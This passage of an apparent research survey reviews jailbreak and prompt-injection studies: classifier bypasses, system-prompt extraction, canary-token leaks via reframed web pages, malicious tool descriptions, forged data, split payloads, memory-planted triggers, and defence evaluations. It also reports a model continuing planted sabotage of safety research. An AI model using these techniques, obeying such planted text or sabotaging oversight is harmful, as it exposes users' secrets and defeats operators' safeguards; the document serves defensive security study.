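| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Detector plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

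Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The system clearly uses less compute, but the gain in security is less certain. The red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with the three or four expected at the older design's rate. That is encouraging but not decisive, and the models, questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

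The drop in refusals is also smaller than the 2025 figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

These averages don't show that false alarms are more common in some fields than in others. Sharma and colleagues saw more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and the linear detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Legitimate and harmful work overlap even more in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing and similar professional work until the company has a better way to limit access to only the people it trusts.

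### Bypasses by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests large developers' safeguards. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack improves by trial and error, and the only feedback it requires is whether the classifier blocked each attempt. UK AISI used a basic human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, which it considers much easier than bypassing the classifiers.

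The institute scored answers to biological misuse questions by the technical details they contained. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and simple improvements to the wording of the questions raised it to 68%. The search took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the average score was 75.6%, and the search took 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

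The low price doesn't reflect the months it took to develop the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The result may not apply to Anthropic's newer design, because UK AISI identifies its Anthropic target by the 3,700-hour record from the 2025 demo. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, later spent about five days applying the technique to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. According to Anthropic, it got some harmful answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

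UK AISI had more success against Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when the model was released, so these results were interim.

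The best-defended models now take longer to break. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI's team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies credits developers' work on safeguards for the improvement, since more capable models were hardly any more resistant.

### One set of 7,826 requests

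Classifiers of this kind cover a few subjects that developers consider especially dangerous. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested a much wider range, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories that include fraud, harassment, privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. The study first appeared in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The rates below come from a later revision, which added Fable 5.1 and stricter judging.

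The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and it used four kinds of attack. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones, up to three levels deep. In iterative rewriting, it read each refusal and revised the prompt, up to twelve times. In one-shot persuasion, it reframed the request once with a human persuasion technique, without feedback. The last kind applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates.

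When the attack software recorded a success, five judge models from different companies evaluated the answer. The success counted only if at least four of them classified the answer as harmful. The success rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded, where an attempt is one complete run of an attack on one request.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
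| Iterative rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises used alone have almost stopped working on these models, even though Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two models tested with them. The attacks that still work change the apparent purpose of a request, and they often work without much persistence. In tree search, about half of the successes against both Fable models came at the first step.

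The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the weakest overall. Across tree search and persuasion combined, attacks succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against it, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. The weak points also differed between models, so an operator who upgrades can't assume that earlier test results still apply. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often for phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and exploit development (21.9%), where success rates against both Fable models were near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%).

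Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it returned nothing. It returned some text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and at 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion rates still differed widely, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to answer. Some may instead come from Fable 5's classifiers, which would also help explain its near-zero rate on cybersecurity.

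Changing the judges changed the absolute rates considerably. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the June version, used a majority vote of three judges and reported a rate of about 11% for tree search against Opus 4.8. One of those judges had agreed with nearly everything the attack software flagged. The new panel is also uneven, with one judge calling 20% of the flagged answers harmful and another 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many votes Franco required, but Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree.

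Franco also attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which makes the comparison with it less reliable. The paper discounts this partly by arguing that the two Fable models were equally vulnerable to tree search once they replied, but its figures of 9.7% and 12.1% don't support that. Given the size of the gap, Fable 5.1 probably is easier to persuade, but the exact ratio is unreliable. All the rates could also be too low, since the judges never saw harmful answers that the attack software had missed.

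Fable 5 did much better in a test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), looks for universal jailbreaks and covers only chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 1,500 combinations of published techniques produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar searches found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a working one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

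The two studies are compatible. FAR.AI tested the subjects that Anthropic guards most heavily and required a method to work on more than three-quarters of the requests in a field. Franco counted single successes across many subjects, most of which are protected only by refusal training. Fable 5 can therefore be very hard to get weapons advice from and still occasionally produce misinformation or harassment.

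### Prefill attacks

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes part of the assistant's side of the conversation. In the strongest form, the attacker supplies the first words of an answer and lets the model complete it. This exploits the same shallow refusals as the optimised suffixes but requires no search. In a weaker form, the attacker inserts whole earlier turns in which the assistant seems to have already cooperated.

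Vendors can withdraw the stronger form, as Anthropic has done for most outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer still has it, because they control the entire token sequence.

Anthropic tested the weaker form on Mythos 5, without Fable 5's additional safeguards. An investigator model planted harmful turns in the assistant's voice, and a judge model scored the severity of what followed. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, its predecessor. The scores are averages over many conversations, so they don't show what share of attacks would succeed.

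UK AISI found the same weakness in a different setting. It gave an early version of Mythos 5 a record in which the model had already begun to sabotage safety research. The model continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. This experiment tested for harmful actions rather than prohibited answers, but together the two results suggest that Mythos 5 is more inclined to stay consistent with what it appears to have done before. In a separate misuse test with safeguards on, Fable 5 was less susceptible overall than Opus 4.8.

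### Uplift and account bans

Experiments like these grade the model's text. None measures uplift, which would require comparing how well people do a task with the model's help and without it. Sharma and colleagues offer only a simple illustration. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process, they would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker might fill the gaps from a textbook or another model.

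The scoring also gives attackers help they would not normally have. In Anthropic's demo, an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Without it, a novice would have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were right. A successful bypass may also provide nothing new. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the bypass behind Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June 2026 also worked on less capable models.

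The experiments also don't show how much account bans would help. UK AISI ran its 660,000-query search from accounts that the companies had exempted from enforcement, and it acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since a classifier that judges them one at a time can't detect such a search in progress. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but the institute doesn't say how many it would take.

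Bans should work best against long searches like that one, which set off the classifiers repeatedly. They would probably be less effective against one-shot persuasion, which may succeed before the account attracts attention, or against someone who reuses a universal jailbreak that another person found.

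## Experiments on leaking the context window

Leaks are easier to score than prohibited answers. Researchers need a checklist and a grader to judge whether an answer about chemistry would help anyone. If they put a known secret into the context window, they only have to check whether it appears in the model's output.

The contents of the context window vary by product. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish material for the current task from material that persists between tasks. Task material includes the user's request, the conversation so far and a record of the agent's earlier tool calls. Persistent material includes memories of past sessions, documents from a knowledge base and the list of installed tools. Besides the system prompt, developers sometimes add credentials, such as a token that lets the agent log in to another service. Even the tool list can be worth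 stealing, since it may reveal a user's profession or employer.

### The canary method

A canary is a fake secret placed in the context to detect leaks. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent an invented access token and mock tools that only record what the model writes. If the model tries to post the token to a stranger's server, the software logs the attempt and sends nothing.

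Each trial has two runs, one with a clean web page and one with a poisoned page. The attack counts as a success only if the model doesn't leak the secret in the clean run but does in the poisoned one. Without the clean run, a model that copies its context into every tool call would look as if an attacker had hijacked it.

### Extracting system prompts

The earliest experiments targeted the system prompt, with the user as the attacker. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested 11 models with prompts they already knew. They wrote five questions asking a model to repeat what it had read, then had GPT-4 produce 100 paraphrases. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. They recovered an average of 67.9% of prompts from the most resistant model, Alpaca-7B, and 95.2% from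 the least resistant, Llama-2-chat-70B. They recovered 86.0% from GPT-4, for less than $1 per prompt. Each attack used many questions, so a single question would succeed less often.

A real attacker doesn't know the true prompt, and a model can easily invent a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the answers to different questions, because copies of the real prompt tend to match each other more closely than invented ones do. They trained a small model to estimate from these similarities how much of the true prompt an answer contained. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for every model they highlighted except Alpaca-7B, for which the figure was about 80%.

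They also attacked commercial products. Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its prompt, and it withheld the text when they asked in English, probably because a filter blocked exact copies. It revealed the prompt when they asked for a Japanese translation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the extracted prompt with a published version. The extracted prompt lacked three of the published sentences and contained a new one, but extractions in several languages matched, so Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

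Zhang and colleagues then built a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped the original attack completely on the three models they first tried. But when they asked for the text in a disguised form, they recovered 68–80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. The filter still worked on Alpaca-7B, which was too weak to follow the instructions for disguising the text. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were still significantly vulnerable to extraction. Neither study covers the current generation of models.

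Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompts are not secrets, and operators would do well to plan for that. A system prompt can still guide a model after an attacker has read it, as long as nothing in it depends on secrecy. It should contain no passwords or customer records, and software should enforce access rules. Publishing the prompt also lets outsiders check what the operator told the model. A text published as Fable 5's system prompt is already circulating.

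The main argument against publishing prompts is commercial. Some products consist of little more than a good prompt on top of someone else's model, and the companies that sell them have an interest in keeping the prompt secret but no reliable way to do so. Using recovered prompts, Zhang and colleagues could also identify which of six models was behind a service in 71.7% of 60 tests.

### The Framing Gap

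In Rahman and Kim's main experiment, the attacker can only write on a web page, which the user asks the agent to summarise. The agent has the canary token and a rule that it may send the token only to one trusted server and may not reveal it to the user. The agent then decides once whether to post data to a web address or finish with a reply.

The experiments began with ten classes of overt attack, including direct commands, text hidden in the page's code, fake policy notices and encoded instructions. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 attempts. The next attacks requested the same leak as if it were a routine requirement. Some pages presented the token as a checksum or configuration value that a valid request had to include, and others gave the attacker's server an address resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 20 attempts for two of the seven reframings and in 70% of attempts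 for a third, while two others never worked. Similar reframing has also worked on Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant.

The other five models were less resistant to begin with. The table shows the share of attempts that leaked the token. The reframed set includes one page without reframing, as a baseline.

| Model | Ten overt classes | Reframed set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
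| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Only GPT-4o resisted every class of overt attack, so the jump from 0% to 100% applies only to that model, on the two pages where it did worst. Reframing made a large difference for every model except Mistral 7B. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and the four open ones are small. The experiment shows that a model can resist a standard set of attacks and still leak when the wording changes, but it doesn't show how often current models would.

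The results also depend heavily on exact wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two pages that had always worked against GPT-4o. The checksum paraphrases had success rates from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%, while the configuration paraphrases averaged 14%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three checksum wordings would have about a 96% chance of finding one that works, but this is a rough estimate based on five paraphrases and one model. Thirteen new pages built around other pretexts failed in all 130 attempts, so an attacker would do much better to copy a page that works than to invent a new one.

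To test whether reframing persuades the model to abandon a refusal, Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality rule. The overt attacks still never worked, and the reframed attacks succeeded in 38.1% of attempts, compared with 31.9% when the rule was present. This difference could easily be chance, because two runs of the same experiment with the rule present had differed by about 8 percentage points. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model had no refusal to abandon, because it treated the planted text as part of the task, which agrees with the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues.

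That diagnosis is convincing for the rule they used, but a better rule made a large difference. When they listed forbidden actions, such as signing or encoding with the token, and banned transmitting it "in any form", GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 attempts. With the list but not the general ban, it leaked in 48.8% of attempts. GPT-4o could follow a confidentiality rule that clearly covered the request, but it did not infer that adding a secret to a checksum counts as disclosing it.

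Rahman and Kim also tried four pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a fake secret. None of the 48 valid attempts leaked the secret. They can't tell whether a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt was responsible. They looked only for leaks in the reply and did not connect any outside accounts.

Their tests of defences suggest why a defence should not rely on wording. A separate model flagged every reframed page, but they had told it what kind of request to look for. A guard that searched outgoing data for the token missed an encoding its designers had not anticipated. SecAlign, a published method for training models to ignore injected instructions, still allowed leaks in 32.5% of attempts on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two controls stopped the reframed attacks without having to recognise them. One allowed posts only to approved servers. The other split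 the agent in two, so that the part reading the page never held the token.

### Leaks through tool arguments

The arguments of a tool call are the values the model fills in, such as a message and its recipient. Many applications show the user only the tool's name or a short summary, so a call can send out private data in an argument without the data appearing in the conversation.

Jia and colleagues studied an attack in which the victim installs a tool that the attacker has published on a public marketplace. The tool's code can send whatever it receives to the attacker, but it can usually read the conversation only if the model passes it as an argument. The researchers trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that would make an agent pass its context to the tool. During training, a description earned a reward when a test agent chose the tool, and a larger one when the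 arguments closely matched the agent's context. The resulting descriptions present the context as information the tool needs to work properly, and contain no obvious command to leak data.

They tested the tools on 200 simulated users whose agents ran on Qwen-3-8B. The agents chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's latest request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the tool list. When they chose the tool, they passed on the request almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1. The score for conversation histories was 0.85. For tool lists, the arguments sent to the tool contained an average of 65% of the installed tools' names. The attack also transferred to GPT-5.1 without further training. GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool for 67–85% of users, depending on the target, and also passed on most of the material.

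The attack was less successful against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. It had 20 tools to choose from, while most of the simulated users had only a few, so the lower rate may be due to the number of tools as well as the model. When Claude Code did choose the malicious tool, it still passed on most of the context.

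Four detectors missed 97–100% of the malicious descriptions, probably because they look for suspicious instructions and these descriptions read like ordinary documentation. Training against prompt injection worked better in one test, where two methods cut the selection rate to 10% or less. That test used an older Llama model that picked the right tool for only 18% of ordinary tasks even before the training, so it provides little evidence about capable agents. The attack's main limitation is that the victim must first install the tool, and the selection rates apply only after that.

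*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a leak that doesn't require a malicious tool. An agent may be allowed to see a customer's details for one purpose but not to send them elsewhere. The attacker controls a document related to the task, such as a compliance memo, and uses it to claim that the details are required. The agent then completes its normal task and adds the private details to a legitimate tool call.

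Dong and colleagues tested five models once each on every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of privacy policy, for 120 sessions in total. The pressure ranged from empty form fields with no memo to a claim that a compliance officer had overridden the rules. The policies ranged from no stated restriction to an explicit ban that took precedence over any memo. The customer profiles were invented, and software captured the models' proposed calls without executing them.

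In 60 sessions, the arguments contained at least one private detail. Leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 90 sessions with a stated restriction, 40 leaked. Under the strictest policy, 8 of 30 sessions leaked, all with Claude models, while the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing. When a model leaked, it usually copied most of the profile, on average 3.25 of the four details.

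The researchers could not recover any arguments from 10 of Haiku's 24 responses but still counted those sessions as free of leaks, which may make Haiku look safer than it is. They also don't report leaks by pressure level, so readers can't rule out that some came from models filling in empty fields without any prompting from an attacker. A clean comparison run, like the one in Rahman and Kim's experiment, would have separated these leaks from those caused by an attack.

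The study gives a good reason to inspect arguments directly. The DeepSeek models leaked details in 26 sessions without writing that they were making an exception to the policy, so a monitor that read only their explanations would have missed those leaks.

### False data and divided payloads

Most defences against injection look for instructions in what should be only data. Choi and colleagues evade these defences by planting false data that the model mistakes for trustworthy data. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address, which the email service supplies, and the message body, which the sender writes. An attacker can imitate the tool's formatting in the body so that the model sees a second email, apparently from a colleague. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the forged email.

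Choi and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, simple questions about tool results that contained forged entries. The models returned the attacker's value in 31.3–43.3% of cases when the results were in JSON, a common data format. For summaries of web pages, they did so in 33.3–100% of cases.

They then compared the two kinds of injection on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases, and forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A low success rate for one kind of injection therefore doesn't show that an agent can resist another.

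A filter trained to recognise injected instructions caught none of the forged data. Adding random tags that an attacker can't predict to field names reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

The main demonstrations on real products involved hijacked actions, not leaks. Forged data made browser agents click the wrong button and coding agents run a stranger's command as if a project's maintainer had recommended it. Asking the user for approval didn't reliably prevent this, because the agent justified the action with the forged information. The same method could cause a leak if an assistant used a forged sender address to decide who gets a file, but the reported rates don't measure this separately.

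An attacker can also hide an instruction by splitting it up. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious instruction into two incomplete pieces and placed them in a long stretch of harmless text. In a third passage, they told the agent to find and combine the pieces, without naming the action or the data. They then used an automated search to rewrite the pieces and the third passage based on the agent's responses.

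The researchers tested seven models on simulated email, GitHub and Slack tasks. With 8,000 tokens of harmless text, the search found a successful attack in an average of 61.4% of scenarios, compared with 32.8% when it had to keep the instruction whole and used no extra text. For scenarios involving data theft, the rates were 66.1% and 38.6%. Each search could run the agent up to 129 times, so these figures do not measure the chance that a single attempt will work. The researchers also assumed that the attacker can repeatedly test a copy of the target.

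The gains varied widely between models. The rate rose from 9.9% to 71.6% for Qwen-3.6-27B but barely changed for GPT-4.1. On Ministral-3-14B, a different search method beat the divided attack. GPT-5.6-Luna was by far the most resistant, and its rate rose from 1.2% to 8.6%.

On the four models with the largest gains, divided instructions succeeded in 75.3% of scenarios with the extra text and in none without it. Adding the same text to whole instructions slightly lowered their success rate, to 25.3%. The search also mattered, since an earlier method that divided instructions without adapting them averaged only 5.1% across all seven models.

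Lee and colleagues also placed the pieces in separate tool results, with some repetition and an extra passage encouraging the agent to connect them. This version succeeded in 47.6% of scenarios with 16,000 tokens of harmless text, but it never worked on GPT-5.6-Luna. A filter that checks each tool result separately would never process the complete instruction.

### Delayed leaks through memory

An agent with long-term memory can store a payload in one session and act on it in a later one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant saves the payload to memory while reading it. The payload stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as health or taxes. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

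After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80–100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. A run counted as a success only if all the personal information in the user's message reached the attacker's address. Das and colleagues optimised the attacks on one set of examples and tested them on another, so these rates don't simply reflect a payload tuned to a single message.

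Attack success rates fell to 5% or less when the assistant saved nothing from sessions in which it had read outside email, but it also lost useful information from those sessions. A stricter policy blocked every attack by preventing the assistant from sending email after it had read untrusted content or recalled a memory derived from such content. Under that policy, the assistant could no longer read a message and send a reply without the user's help.

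### What mock tools leave untested

A mock tool can show that a model tried to send a secret, but not that an attacker would have received it. A real application might remove the private field, ask the user for approval or block the destination. Dong and colleagues therefore distinguish between generating a forbidden argument and executing the call, and they measure only whether the model generates the argument. Jia and colleagues also focus on what the agent passes to the tool, and rely on earlier work for the code that would send it out.

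Simple tests can also underestimate an attacker. Rahman and Kim's agent makes only one decision, so it can't try again after a blocked call or send a secret in several parts. Their guard might fail against either tactic. A low leak rate may also mean only that the model didn't attempt the leak during that test. *PerMIT* (2026), which tests a defence for agent memory, separately tries to pass an attacker's address directly to the email tool, which tests the control on sending email even when the model doesn't attempt the leak itself.

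Fake secrets can also make a guard look more reliable than it would be with real data. A random string is easy to find in a log and never appears in ordinary text, so a guard that searches for it will almost never raise a false alarm. Real private information may be a common name, a diagnosis or a sentence that the model can paraphrase. The fake secret in Rahman and Kim's task also had no legitimate use, whereas a working agent must often send a credential to one service and withhold it from another. Rahman and Kim leave that harder test to later work.

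## Red-team competitions and developers' tests

The simplest way to compare models is to run the same attacks on all of them. Anyone can repeat such a test, and the results are easy to rank. But developers can train against a published set of attacks, and an attacker who faces a new defence will write new attacks.

### AgentDojo's fixed attack

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues also used. Several developers of defences adopted it. Each scenario combines a task from the user, such as listing the people invited to a meeting, with a task from the attacker, such as emailing a stranger. The attacker's request is in a tool result that the agent has to read. Software then checks whether the agent completed each task.

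The benchmark comes with ready-made attacks. The usual one is a message written to look as if it came from the user, with instructions for the agent to do the attacker's task first. Its wording is the same for every model and defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried this attack on GPT-5 Mini with no defence, and it never worked, so a developer could have put a useless filter in front of that model and reported a perfect score. They then used an automated search to rewrite the planted text up to 800 times per scenario, and found a working attack on the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

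Developers still report results for the template. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam, the company's open-weight model, on a modified version of AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 attempts. The rate fell to 0.3% when Reflection added a short policy to the developer's instructions telling the agent to treat tool results as data.

Reflection warns that these figures cover only one fixed attack, and another test of Beam supports the warning. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems for their developers, gave its automated attacker, Shade, up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Few individual attempts succeeded, but Shade could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on Claude models, so an attacker trained on Beam might do better.

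### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best candidates and uses them to write the next ones. In the search version, a language model writes new candidates using the target's responses to earlier ones and scores from a second model. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model's weights change as it learns what works. The researchers also tried a method that uses the target's gradients, which they consider unreliable, and ran a contest for human attackers.

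They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo. The table below gives the share of scenarios in which each kind of attack succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack. All the rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except Meta SecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Fixed template | Search, up to 800 tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
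| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Neither helps much against a payload that presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request then only reinforces the apparent need for that step. RPO, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, failed in 98% of cases.

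Meta SecAlign and StruQ train a model on examples of injection so that it learns to ignore them, and Circuit Breakers does something similar for jailbreaks. Attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers succeeded in every case. Most of the successful attacks on these trained models imitated system-level text, which fits the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues compare the result to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect against new ones. Training worked better when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's repeated retraining of its browser agent is closer to that approach.

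Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers that scan text for signs of an attack. The payloads that got past them often read like office notes about a company procedure. A stricter filter would catch more of these but also block more legitimate notes, and two of the four already nearly halve the amount of ordinary work the agent gets done. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

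The last two defences rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden its instructions. The researchers trained an attacker to write text that passed this check but still redefined the main model's task. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with an instruction to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from planted text. When the attacking model was given details of how MELON worked, it wrote payloads that told the agent to ignore them when summarising. On Llama 3.3 70B, those details raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95% of scenarios.

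More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest, and together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

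The contest also shows that a defence that can be broken can still make attacks harder. MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Spotlighting seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to attack, as the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. However, each comparison used only one pair of tasks, and people put different amounts of effort into each challenge.

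Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave aside the resources an attack requires. They assume a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the detector's confidence score. That is the right standard for a claim of security, but an operator also needs to know how much harder a defence makes an attack. Most of these defences made it only a little harder. Without a defence, the search typically needed 13 queries to break a scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 20 against MELON and 46 against PIGuard.

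The researchers left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on such a design would fail automatically in most of the chosen scenarios, because planted text can't add a step to the plan.

### Gray Swan's public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger contest, which Gray Swan designed with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3.2%.

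The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used ordinary tools such as email, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation and left a space for the payload in one email, file or web page. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

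An attack also had to stay hidden from the user. The organisers added this rule because users tend to read an agent's final answer, not the long record of its tool calls. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the final reply gave any sign of it. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the software check and two used only the judge model.

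Counting only concealed attacks makes the models look safer than they would if every harmful action counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check. More resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1–3% of attempts. For data theft, the rates for all harmful actions are often more relevant, because a user who notices that an assistant has emailed a stranger can't get the email back.

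When concealment was required, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round. On every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Models' scores on a difficult science test, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability, didn't reliably predict their resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same but differed in resistance, with attacks on Kimi K2 succeeding 4.8% of the time. The developer's training seems to matter more. Success rates also varied by type of agent, from 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools to 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Opus 4.5 was unusual in being most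 vulnerable as a computer-use agent.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44–81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest one available.

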